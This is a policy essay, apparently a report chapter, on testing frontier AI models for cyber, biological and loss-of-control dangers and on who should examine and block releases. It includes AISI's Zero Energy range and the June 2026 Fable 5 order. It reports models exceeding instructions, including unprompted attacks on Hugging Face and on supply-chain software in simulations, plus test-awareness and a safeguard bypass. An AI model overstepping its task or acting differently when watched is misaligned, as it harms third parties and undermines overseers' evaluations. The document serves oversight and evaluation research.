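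## Running the tests and judging what they show

Evaluators with good access to a model still have to turn a general worry into a finding that a regulator can use. IAEA inspectors who open a drum of plutonium know what to measure and roughly how much would make a bomb, but AI evaluators have to decide for themselves, before the first test, what to measure and what result would count as dangerous.

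### Naming the harm and choosing the tasks

"Is this model dangerous?" is too vague to test. Testers need to specify the harm and who or what would cause it. For example, they might test whether an amateur could grow a pathogen with the model's help, or whether the model could break into a company's network with no human involved. These need quite different tests, because the amateur's success also depends on how well they can do the laboratory work.

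OpenAI defines "Critical", its highest level of cyber risk, fairly specifically. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches it if it can take a broad goal and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish. The definition doesn't specify how strong the defences must be, so evaluators have to build a target and argue that it is well defended.

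Many of the same skills help defenders find and repair flaws, and the Frontier Model Forum points out that companies have to weigh this benefit too. But evaluators should measure only what a model can do and leave the weighing to whoever decides about its release.

Evaluators can't safely test the harm itself, so they choose tasks that stand in for it. For cyberattacks, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses cyber ranges, which it describes as simulated networks that a model must attack from first access to final goal. For biology, volunteers can carry out harmless laboratory work that needs the same skills as growing a pathogen. For loss of control, evaluators can give a model an ordinary job in a simulated workplace, with realistic tools and an opportunity to exceed its instructions.

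People are bad at predicting which tasks will be hard for a model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports how two OpenAI models did on challenges that involve finding flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, 30% and 39%. Chance may explain the small differences, but Astra's score was double Sol's on the Medium challenges and more than four times Sol's on the Easy ones, so an evaluator who had used only the Medium challenges would have seen a much smaller gap between the models than one who had used only the Easy ones.

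### Ability, tendency and safeguards

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model can do at its best. Evaluators also need to know what the model tends to do without being asked and what its safeguards prevent. Each of the three requires a different test set-up.

| | Cyber | Biology | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | Can it take over a simulated network with safeguards off? | Do volunteers do better laboratory work with its help? | Can it escape a closed environment when told to try? |
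| What does it tend to do? | Does it attack systems outside its assignment? | Does it offer hazardous details that nobody requested? | Does it exceed its instructions when a task gets difficult? |
| What do its safeguards prevent? | Can a determined customer still get help with an attack? | Can a customer get hazardous instructions past the filters? | Does monitoring stop the model in time? |

The Hugging Face break-in was evidence of both ability and tendency. OpenAI had told its agents to show their hacking skills, and their success suggested ability. They also attacked another company without being told to, which suggested a tendency.

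Tendencies are harder to summarise, because they vary with the situation. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's claim that the model excels at "respecting task boundaries". But in September 2026 AISI found that, in simulations, Astra was more likely than earlier OpenAI models to make unauthorised attacks on software that others depend on. Both could be right, because a model might respect limits in most office work and ignore them when a security task offers a shortcut. Evaluators therefore need to test models in many varied situations, without hinting at the misbehaviour they are looking for.

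### Measuring help to a human attacker

Evaluators can run a human uplift study to learn whether a model helps people. They randomly assign volunteers to two groups, give only one group the model, and compare how well each group does. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) applies four standard checks from other sciences. Evaluators ask whether a difference in results could be chance, whether the model caused it, whether the tasks measure the skill in question, and whether the result would hold for other people and places. The paper adds a fifth requirement, that outsiders can verify and repeat the study.

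Small studies are often too imprecise to show whether a model helps. Suppose 8 of 40 volunteers complete a laboratory task without the model and 14 of another 40 complete it with the model. The success rate rises from 20% to 35%, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +34 percentage points. The model may not help amateurs at all, or it may more than double their chances of success. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 15 points, the evaluators would need about 140 people in each group.

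A large trial takes months, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about such problems for *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*. The solutions they collected include shared libraries of standard tasks and systems that track versions, so that evaluators don't have to design every study from scratch. The United States has no settled method yet. NIST, the US standards agency, is inviting comments until 22 February 2027 on a first draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

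### Getting the model's best performance

Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance with suitable tools, prompts and further training. Without it, evaluators may mistake a badly equipped model for a weak one. The consulting firm Booz Allen ranked 18 models by how well they attacked a network, and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th, scoring 13 against 80 for Claude Mythos. The firm then retested Sonnet 5 with added software. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, the retest undercut the ranking.

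The computing budget matters as much as the tools. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task for estimates it made in February 2026. That November, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest range used 73.1 million tokens. The February limit would have stopped a typical run about 3% of the way through, and the evaluators would have recorded a failure.

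Evaluators can't try every tool and budget, so they have to decide which attackers to imitate. A state intelligence service could afford a lot of computing power. A lone amateur might have only a few hundred dollars, but that is now enough for a surprisingly capable attack.

### Testing the safeguards separately

The published tests of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, measured its abilities and its safeguards separately. According to TechInformed, K3 never achieved the most serious result in 41 tasks involving flaws in part of the Chrome browser, while the strongest comparison models achieved it in 20 on average. The testing agencies also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A later Moonshot model with the same safeguards would therefore be dangerous if it were better at carrying out those attacks.

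A safeguard's average performance can mislead because attackers can try again. If filters block 99% of attempts to get help with an attack, a person who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Evaluators should report how long skilled people needed to defeat the safeguards, as well as how many requests from a fixed list the model refused. Both measures are of little use for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards.

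### What zero successes can prove

Suppose a model attempts a dangerous task 30 times and never succeeds. Its true success rate could still be about 10%. If it succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance of n failures in a row is

(1 − p)^n.

The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result is the one at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

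p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 30 attempts the exact answer is 9.5%, and the 3/n rule gives 10%. If the true rate were any higher, evaluators would see 30 failures in a row less than one time in 20. An attacker who could try ten times at a 10% success rate would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

Evaluators need about 300 clean attempts to lower the limit to 1%, and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%. This is a particular problem for tendencies, since even a rare one will appear often once customers give the model millions of tasks. A report should also state the number of attempts, because the limit depends on it. Neither of the models that Irregular tested solved an Elite challenge, the hardest kind. A model that failed all of 10 attempts could still have a success rate as high as 26%, while the limit after 100 failures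 would be 3%.

The attempts must also be independent, but often they are not. The rule gives a limit of about 7% for Kimi K3's 41 failures. But all 41 tasks concerned the same part of one browser, so a single gap in K3's knowledge might explain every failure. Evaluators can infer little from this result about K3's chances against other software.

NIST similarly distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. Repeating the same 30 questions improves the estimate of benchmark accuracy but is no substitute for new questions when estimating generalised accuracy. Regulators usually care about generalised accuracy, because attackers will not limit themselves to the evaluator's questions.

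Evaluators can save computing power by concentrating it where the result is uncertain. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that keeps running a test until the estimate is precise or stable enough. Evaluators should set the stopping rule in advance, because otherwise they could stop when the result looks good.

### Writing the finding

A finding should state the test conditions and the uncertainty in the result. NIST notes that some published benchmark results leave out the uncertainty. An evaluator should report that "with safeguards off and a budget of $500 per attempt, the model failed all 30 attempts to enter this simulated bank," rather than that "the model cannot hack a bank," so that readers can see the limits of the result.

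Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI gave the model's strong performance as the reason, but a company could write the same sentence because its tests were too weak to tell. A regulator should always require the reason, because better tests might clear a model that had been tested poorly but probably wouldn't clear one that had performed alarmingly well.

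### The AI Security Institute's hardest network

AISI's test of OpenAI's latest models shows what a careful evaluation can establish. Working with the security firm SpecterOps, the institute built a cyber range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Designing, building and securing the range took five months. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as testing whether models can find and use a way through a carefully designed company network when nobody has planted one. In earlier ranges, AISI had deliberately left a weak route for models to find.

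The evaluators gave each model no guidance beyond the goal of taking administrator control of the company's research systems. They had turned off the models' cyber safeguards and the internet connection. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they ran GPT-6.2 Astra through the range between 10 and 13 November, before its public release. OpenAI published its safety report on the model on 17 November, but AISI's results did not become public until 1 December.

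GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and a technical fault unrelated to the model cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

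The reasoning behind the 3/n rule also applies when every run succeeds. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate on this range of at least about 78%, and 11 in 11 at least 76%. The runs do not show which Astra model is more reliable, though the newer one is clearly faster and cheaper.

Progress since the spring had been rapid. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network. AISI reports that the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Zero Energy is significantly harder, but AISI cannot say by how much, so comparing 3 in 10 with 12 in 12 does not give a rate of improvement.

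Both Astra models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools instead of only applying known techniques. AISI had not seen this in its ranges before. This behavior matters for real networks because defenders prepare mainly for techniques they know.

The test differed from an attack on a real company in several ways, and these do not all point in the same direction.

| Condition in the test | What it means for real networks |
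|---|---|
| Automated protection, but no security team watching | Real defenders might notice an intruder and stop it |
| A setup error that gave the models extra access to internal systems | The result is better evidence about moving through a network than about getting in |
| One Windows protection turned off, and no software updates from September 2026 or later | A well-maintained network would be harder to attack, a neglected one easier |
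| A small network with no cloud services or real users | An intruder has fewer ways in but less to search |
| No internet access | A real attacker could look things up and download tools |
| One narrow goal | Success does not show that a model could keep its access or cause damage |

The setup error is the most awkward of these. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models had no login details but in effect started with a foothold inside the network. AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, so even experienced evaluators make such mistakes. It disclosed the error, and the next version will test starting outside the network and starting inside it separately.

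The test's lack of a security team matters more to a company wondering whether it is safe. A typical run would have given defenders more than 15 hours to notice something. But the models did not need to avoid detection, so the test cannot show how well they would have done so against people looking for them.

The test does show a serious capability. Once they have some access to a small, well-designed network, both Astra models can reliably take over its most sensitive part without human help, for a few hundred dollars. AISI concludes that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both. That conclusion is reasonable for the part of the Critical definition about planning and carrying out a new attack, although the head start leaves some doubt about whether the models did all of it.

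AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that its results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, so they do not show what an ordinary customer can do. OpenAI says it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for high-risk cyber requests and extra checks on anyone who wants broader access. Zero Energy was not designed to test how well those safeguards work. AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, who might do better with a model than either would alone.

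### Why a pass is weaker evidence than a fail

A model fails a safety evaluation if it shows a dangerous ability and passes otherwise. One genuine success proves that the ability exists, and better tools or a larger budget can only add to it, which is why AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". A pass is reliable only if the evaluators tried hard enough to elicit the ability.

GPT-5.6 Sol technically passed the Zero Energy test, but AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Sol had also been involved in two of the incidents that summer in which models went beyond AISI's tests. A regulator who read only the Zero Energy result could easily have thought Sol safer than it was.

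Tests also become too easy. For years, evaluators could show that a model was safe by giving it a simple part of a dangerous task and watching it fail, since a model that can't do the simple part can't do the whole. Once models can do the simple part, this no longer works and evaluators need a harder test. AISI tracks progress with a "time horizon", the length of the tasks a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that the horizon for cyber tasks at 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the horizon would have more than doubled during the five months AISI spent on the Zero Energy range, and newer models have since exceeded the trend. AISI expected the range to remain difficult for much longer, but models solved it the first time they tried.

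Some models also recognise when they are being tested and may behave better then. Evaluators can't rely on a model's reasoning text to reveal this, as with GPT-5.6 Sol.

These problems cast far more doubt on a pass than on a fail. Evaluators can still mistake a safe model for a dangerous one, for example if a range contains an accidental shortcut, as Zero Energy did. But when a model completes a task, they can check the record to see how it did so. They often can't tell from the record of a failed attempt what a better-equipped model would have done next.

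### Making the developer argue its case

Because passing a test is weak evidence that a model is safe, regulators could require the developer to show why its model is safe enough. This usually takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument that divides one large claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms in Britain must produce one.

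For a frontier model, the main claim might be that its release will not enable an amateur to make a biological weapon. The developer could argue that the model lacks the ability, citing uplift studies. If the model has the ability, the developer would have to show that the safeguards withstand determined attackers, or that monitoring would catch an attacker in time. Such an argument is more useful than a list of benchmark scores because the developer has to treat a passed test as evidence and explain its limits, and reviewers can see which claim the argument depends on most and challenge it.

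The main weakness of a safety case is that its author wants to conclude that the system is safe. In September 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that those responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for more than 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. The dangers that led to the fire had been in the design for decades.

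AI developers have the same incentive and much less operating history. METR found that Anthropic's judgement about automated research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which is thin evidence for an important claim. Doubt also accumulates in long arguments. If a safety case depends on five independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only 77%. That calculation also leaves out any danger the safety case's writers didn't think of.

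A safety case works only if independent experts can test its claims and have a reason to look for mistakes. It helps evaluators ask better questions, but they still need the access and tests to answer them.

### No kilogram of danger

Even good evaluators would find it hard to compare their results, because they have no agreed unit. The IAEA's significant quantity, 8 kg for plutonium, gives inspectors everywhere the same detection goal. AI evaluators report solved ranges, percentages of challenges and differences between groups of volunteers, and nobody can convert one into another. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

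AISI's time horizon looks most like a unit of measurement, because evaluators can compare it, in hours, between models. But it depends on the tasks, token limit and reliability they choose. In November 2025 AISI had estimated that the horizon doubled every eight months, or grew 2.8-fold a year. The February estimate implies nearly 6-fold annual growth. An hour of expert hacking also has no fixed relation to an hour of laboratory work, so each danger would need its own scale.

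The significant quantity shows that a unit can be useful without being exact. The Nagasaki bomb contained less than 8 kg of plutonium, yet governments still use that figure because they have agreed on it. They could likely agree on reference tasks for each danger in the same way, along with the score at which stricter controls begin. But the amount of plutonium in a bomb has changed little in decades, whereas after a single round of tests, success rates on Zero Energy could no longer separate the two best models tested. Governments would have to replace their reference tasks often and agree on a new score each time.

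## Who tests, and who can stop a release

Once governments have agreed on tasks and scores, someone has to run the tests and decide whether the developer may release the model. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA both sets the American cyber standard and applies it. Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists in October 2026, proposes catching the NSA's errors by adding an independent assessor between the developers and the agencies. Officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. The proposal is based on FedRAMP, the American programme in which outside assessors check cloud services before federal agencies use them.

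A mandatory regime should copy this separation, because a tester who also decides on release has a reason to slant the findings towards the decision they prefer.

### Four possible examiners

Government institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute take no fees from developers and can use classified knowledge about weapons. But politicians control them, as became clear when CAISI's public reports were paused and the British institute briefly lost access to new American models.

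Private evaluators such as METR and Irregular have much of the practical skill in testing frontier models and can pay market salaries. But they usually depend on developers for access, and often for income.

Liu would give the assessor's job to federally funded research and development centres, organisations that work almost entirely for the American government under long contracts. Those contracts restrict outside work, so the centres don't rely on developers' money. Candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Liu accepts that an extra assessor would add time and cost, but thinks this is manageable because the centres already have secure buildings and technical staff.

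The centres would be less independent of the government, however. Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint them, so they would be checking a standard written by the NSA, which is part of the department sponsoring them. The department also buys AI, and in 2026 it had a dispute with Anthropic over how the military could use the company's models.

Another option is to station examiners inside the companies. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned American proposal from November 2026, would place a team of federal examiners at each company developing the most advanced models. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models and would review safeguards while the company was still building a model. The precedents are bank supervisors, nuclear plant inspectors and Pentagon staff in weapons factories.

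Resident examiners could catch problems that pre-release tests would miss. An examiner at OpenAI in May 2026 might have learned that models under test were reaching the open internet, weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. But examiners who work beside a company's staff every day may come to see its risks as the company does. The American nuclear regulator limits this by moving its resident inspectors to another plant after a few years.

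The same proposal would have government agencies publish AI hazard levels within six months, with required safeguards for each level. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The idea comes from nuclear hazard categories and laboratory biosafety levels. Nuclear categories depend largely on how much radioactive material a building holds, whereas examiners would have to test an AI model before assigning it a level. Six months is enough for a first version, but the agencies would have to keep revising it.

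| Examiner | Independence | Expertise | Secrecy | Speed | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | No developer's money, but politicians control it | Strong if it can recruit, especially on weapons | Can use classified information | Fast once it has staff and tests | Politicians silence or redirect it |
| Accredited private evaluators | Weak if developers choose and pay them | Strong on frontier models | Little access to classified information | Quick to hire and adapt | They go easy on clients |
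| Federally funded research centres | No developer's money, but reliant on a sponsoring department | Strong in defence and cybersecurity | Cleared staff and secure sites | Slower, since they add a step | They defer to their sponsor |
| Resident examiners | Public employees who work beside company staff | Detailed knowledge of one company | See company secrets and can hold clearances | Fastest to notice a problem | They adopt the company's view |

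A regime can combine these examiners. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for companies and third parties to test models, and for mandatory government testing of those at the true frontier before release. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before deployment. A government institute could lead on weapons and cyberattacks, private evaluators could repeat its most important tests, and resident examiners could watch what happens between releases. Each might then expose the others' mistakes.

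### Paying for an honest answer

In December 2026 the White House announced that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December, then release its next model before the auditor reports.

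The companies will also choose and pay these auditors. An auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups told the Senate in September that audits must be mandatory and independent.

An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are paid can affect what they report. Factories there hired and paid their own auditors. In the experiment, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the payment method contributed by itself. An AI evaluation also requires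 more judgement than a smoke reading, which would make leniency harder to detect.

Anthropic proposes similar remedies in its June 2026 framework for American law. Developers would have to hire a qualified evaluator with no financial interest in them. Because companies might shop around for the most lenient one, agencies could rate evaluators and randomly assign the top-rated ones, particularly in high-stakes cases. Funding could come from the government or a shared industry fund. Random assignment should be the norm, although it will achieve little until there are enough qualified evaluators.

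A levy on all covered developers would be the simplest way to fund testing. Each company would pay whether or not it liked the findings, and the regulator would pay the evaluators. The levy would also reduce the need for gifts from developers. Anthropic has promised the US government staff and "a significant compute allocation" for testing and research. Such help is useful, but a tester who relies on a company's computers has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

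### What testing would cost

A rough budget shows whether money is the main obstacle. Nobody has published settled figures for such a regime, so these are assumptions:

- The regulator orders 20 full evaluations a year.
- Each takes 12 evaluators eight weeks, including four weeks with the model and four for preparation and writing.
- An evaluator spends 40 weeks a year on evaluations.
- An equal number of staff build new tests and run secure systems.
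- Benefits, offices and security add 50% to pay.
- Computing costs $1 million per evaluation.

The evaluations take 20 × 12 × 8 = 1,920 person-weeks, which requires 48 evaluators. Other staff bring the total to 96 people. The table's pay figures are the top of the range that Andersson Sundén and colleagues give for arms-control inspectors and the bottom of their range for senior frontier AI engineers.

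| Annual cost | At inspectors' pay | At engineers' pay |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per person | $130,000 | $500,000 |
| Pay and overheads per person | $195,000 | $750,000 |
| 96 staff | $18.7 million | $72 million |
| Computing | $20 million | $20 million |
| Total | $38.7 million | $92 million |

The industry can afford even the larger sum. Suppose ten covered developers have combined AI revenue of $50 billion. A levy proportional to revenue would take about 0.18%, so a company earning $500 million would pay about $920,000. Splitting the bill equally would cost small developers much more. The same company would pay $9.2 million, or 1.8% of its revenue. Tripling the number of evaluations, without adding staff to build tests, would raise the larger sum to $204 million.

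Hiring would be harder, because a single inspectorate with 96 staff would need a large share of the world's few hundred full-time independent evaluators. Training newcomers takes time, and civil service pay scales may keep a government from matching even the bottom of the engineers' salary range.

Rules that protect examiners' independence can make it harder to recruit and keep them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical weapons inspectorate loses experienced staff because it limits their service to seven years. An AI inspectorate could instead rotate examiners between companies and let them stay in the job. It also needs to temporarily bar former examiners from joining companies they have tested. A one-year ban is expensive for someone who could earn $500,000 at one of those companies, so the regulator may have to pay former examiners while it lasts.

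### Anthropic's proposal for a power to block

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft and argues that the government should be able to block or reverse their release. Qualified third parties would test models above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The power to block would cover only these dangers, with safeguards against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism.

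Aviation also shows the risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees carry out much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI agency that lacked its own experts would be similarly tempted to rely on the developers' staff.

The accompanying framework is more cautious than the essay. It recommends testing and disclosure but offers the blocking power as a set of options. In one of them, an agency could act on any of four grounds:

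1. The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluation.
2. The evaluator was not qualified or disinterested enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
4. The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm from the models as deployed, even with their safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines or a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the problem. In extreme cases it could restrict models already in use. Most of these remedies come after release, so a mandatory regime would need a clearer requirement that developers wait for test results before releasing a model.

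One optional safeguard would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of the risk. It would protect companies from officials with a grudge. But if a lenient evaluator missed a danger and a government laboratory found it, the agency could act only if it also showed that the evaluator lacked qualifications, independence, time or access. A better rule would let the agency rely on its own tests if it gave the evidence to the developer and a court.

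Anthropic stands to benefit from these rules. It can afford tests that a smaller rival might not, and predictable rules would reassure its investors. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic published the rules the same week it released Claude Fable 5, shortly after filing draft papers to sell shares to the public. But the framework would also bind Anthropic and let evaluators publish criticism of a developer's conduct, so it makes sense to judge the details separately from Anthropic's motive.

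### The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government showed that week that it could already stop a release. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 was available only to selected partners, for cyber defence.

On 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., cited an unexplained "national security threat", and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and a second model. A formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

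The letter required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could access the models, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The letter did not order Anthropic to switch the models off, but the company had no reliable way to check every user's nationality at once, so it disabled both models for everyone. The export control therefore had the effect of a worldwide recall. According to Aerdts, the Dutch government received no warning, although it judged the direct effect on competitiveness small because good alternatives remained available.

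Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. A report by Amazon researchers prompted the order. They had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to make the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

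Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the letter gave no details and that the government had provided only verbal evidence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that all eight other models it tried could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic was judging its own product, but it named the models, so the government could check the claim.

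The officials still had a reason to worry. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, and only safeguards kept Fable 5's users from the same abilities. A small gap in those safeguards might have led to a larger one. Anthropic replied that despite thousands of hours of testing by the company, the American and British governments and others, nobody had found a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous help. The evidence Anthropic described could justify an urgent investigation but was a weak basis for cutting off every user.

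The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts their number at more than 100. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* notes that the government's letter did not mention Fable 5. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also led to more refusals of harmless programming requests. Anthropic says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and access to both models returned the next day.

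Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models and work with the government on protocols for future ones. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, a Reuters report on techpartner.news.

The legal basis was doubtful too. According to Mayer Brown, treating a model as an export-controlled item is novel. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

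Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Amazon's report gave officials a separate reason for the June order, but outsiders could not rule out retaliation because there was no published standard to judge the order against.

### A decision that others can check

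According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three American bills would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the legal power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies, have models tested before internal or public deployment, and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

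An understaffed regulator can hold up a safe model indefinitely if companies need its approval, and may let a dangerous one through if it has to act to block a release. A fixed deadline reduces both problems. For example, evaluators could have 20 business days to test the model and officials another 10 to decide, or six weeks in all. If officials missed the deadline, the developer could release a hosted model unless they had given written reasons for one extension. An open-weight model should always need explicit approval, because nobody can recall it once it is released.

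The law also has to define how much danger is too much. In June, Anthropic argued that the bypass added nothing to what other public models could do. This comparison prevents a regulator from banning one product while an equally dangerous one stays on sale. But if it were the only test, each model could be slightly more dangerous than the last and still pass, so the regulator should use this comparison alongside a fixed limit that no model may exceed. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale that rates bypasses by how much ability they unlock, how many tasks they work for, how easily an attacker can use them and how easy they are to find. A regulator could adapt this scale, provided that the companies did not control the final version.

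Officials need options between full release and a ban. They could limit access to vetted users, require a stronger filter or order closer monitoring, and set a date for reviewing each condition. The 26 June exemption and Anthropic's new filter were conditions of this kind, but the two sides negotiated them after millions of people had started using the product.

A developer should receive the evidence and be able to appeal quickly to a court. Judges and experts with security clearances can examine any dangerous technical details in private. The regulator also needs power to suspend a model after release, because new evidence may appear, as it did with Fable 5. Anthropic's framework suggests that emergency measures could lapse after a set period unless a court upholds them. This is a good compromise for a hosted model. Under this rule, the government could have acted on 12 June but would then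 have had to defend its evidence before a judge.

A cabinet secretary with the power to stop a release can act quickly but answers to the president, who may want to help or punish a particular company. A commission with fixed terms and members from both parties would be slower but better protected from that pressure, if the courts upheld limits on firing its members. The commission could make ordinary decisions and leave the secretary a temporary power to stop releases in an emergency.

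### Delay, incumbents and weaker state laws

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the bill's biggest problem. At the pace Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in February, the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete would grow about 14-fold in that time. During those 18 months, the United States could block models without most of the tests and standards meant to guide such decisions, much as in June.

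The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the most important requirements in OpenAI's proposals for a federal law rely on testing methods that do not yet exist, and that passing the law sooner will not produce them. The regulator should start with dangers for which evaluators already have useful tests, such as cyberattacks, and add others as methods improve. For dangers that still lack such tests, it could require developers to justify a release without claiming that a standard test had cleared the model.

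Mandatory testing could entrench the largest companies, which already have safety staff and money for lawyers. A proportional levy would address much of the direct cost, but not the delay. A six-week delay may hurt a start-up with one product more than a company with several. The regulator could help by providing standard test software and examining small developers' models first, without relaxing the safety standard.

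State laws offer some protection against a weak or captured federal regulator. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported in September that a Senate draft would let the federal government block releases but would override state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies urged senators not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. Anthropic would accept an override only if the federal regime were at least as strict as Anthropic's strongest proposals, and then only for specific functions such as catastrophic-risk testing. None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compared overrides stronger state laws. California and New York cannot yet stop a release, but under any of these bills their legislatures could still add that power if the federal regulator failed to use its own.

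## Making tests valid across borders and finding untested models

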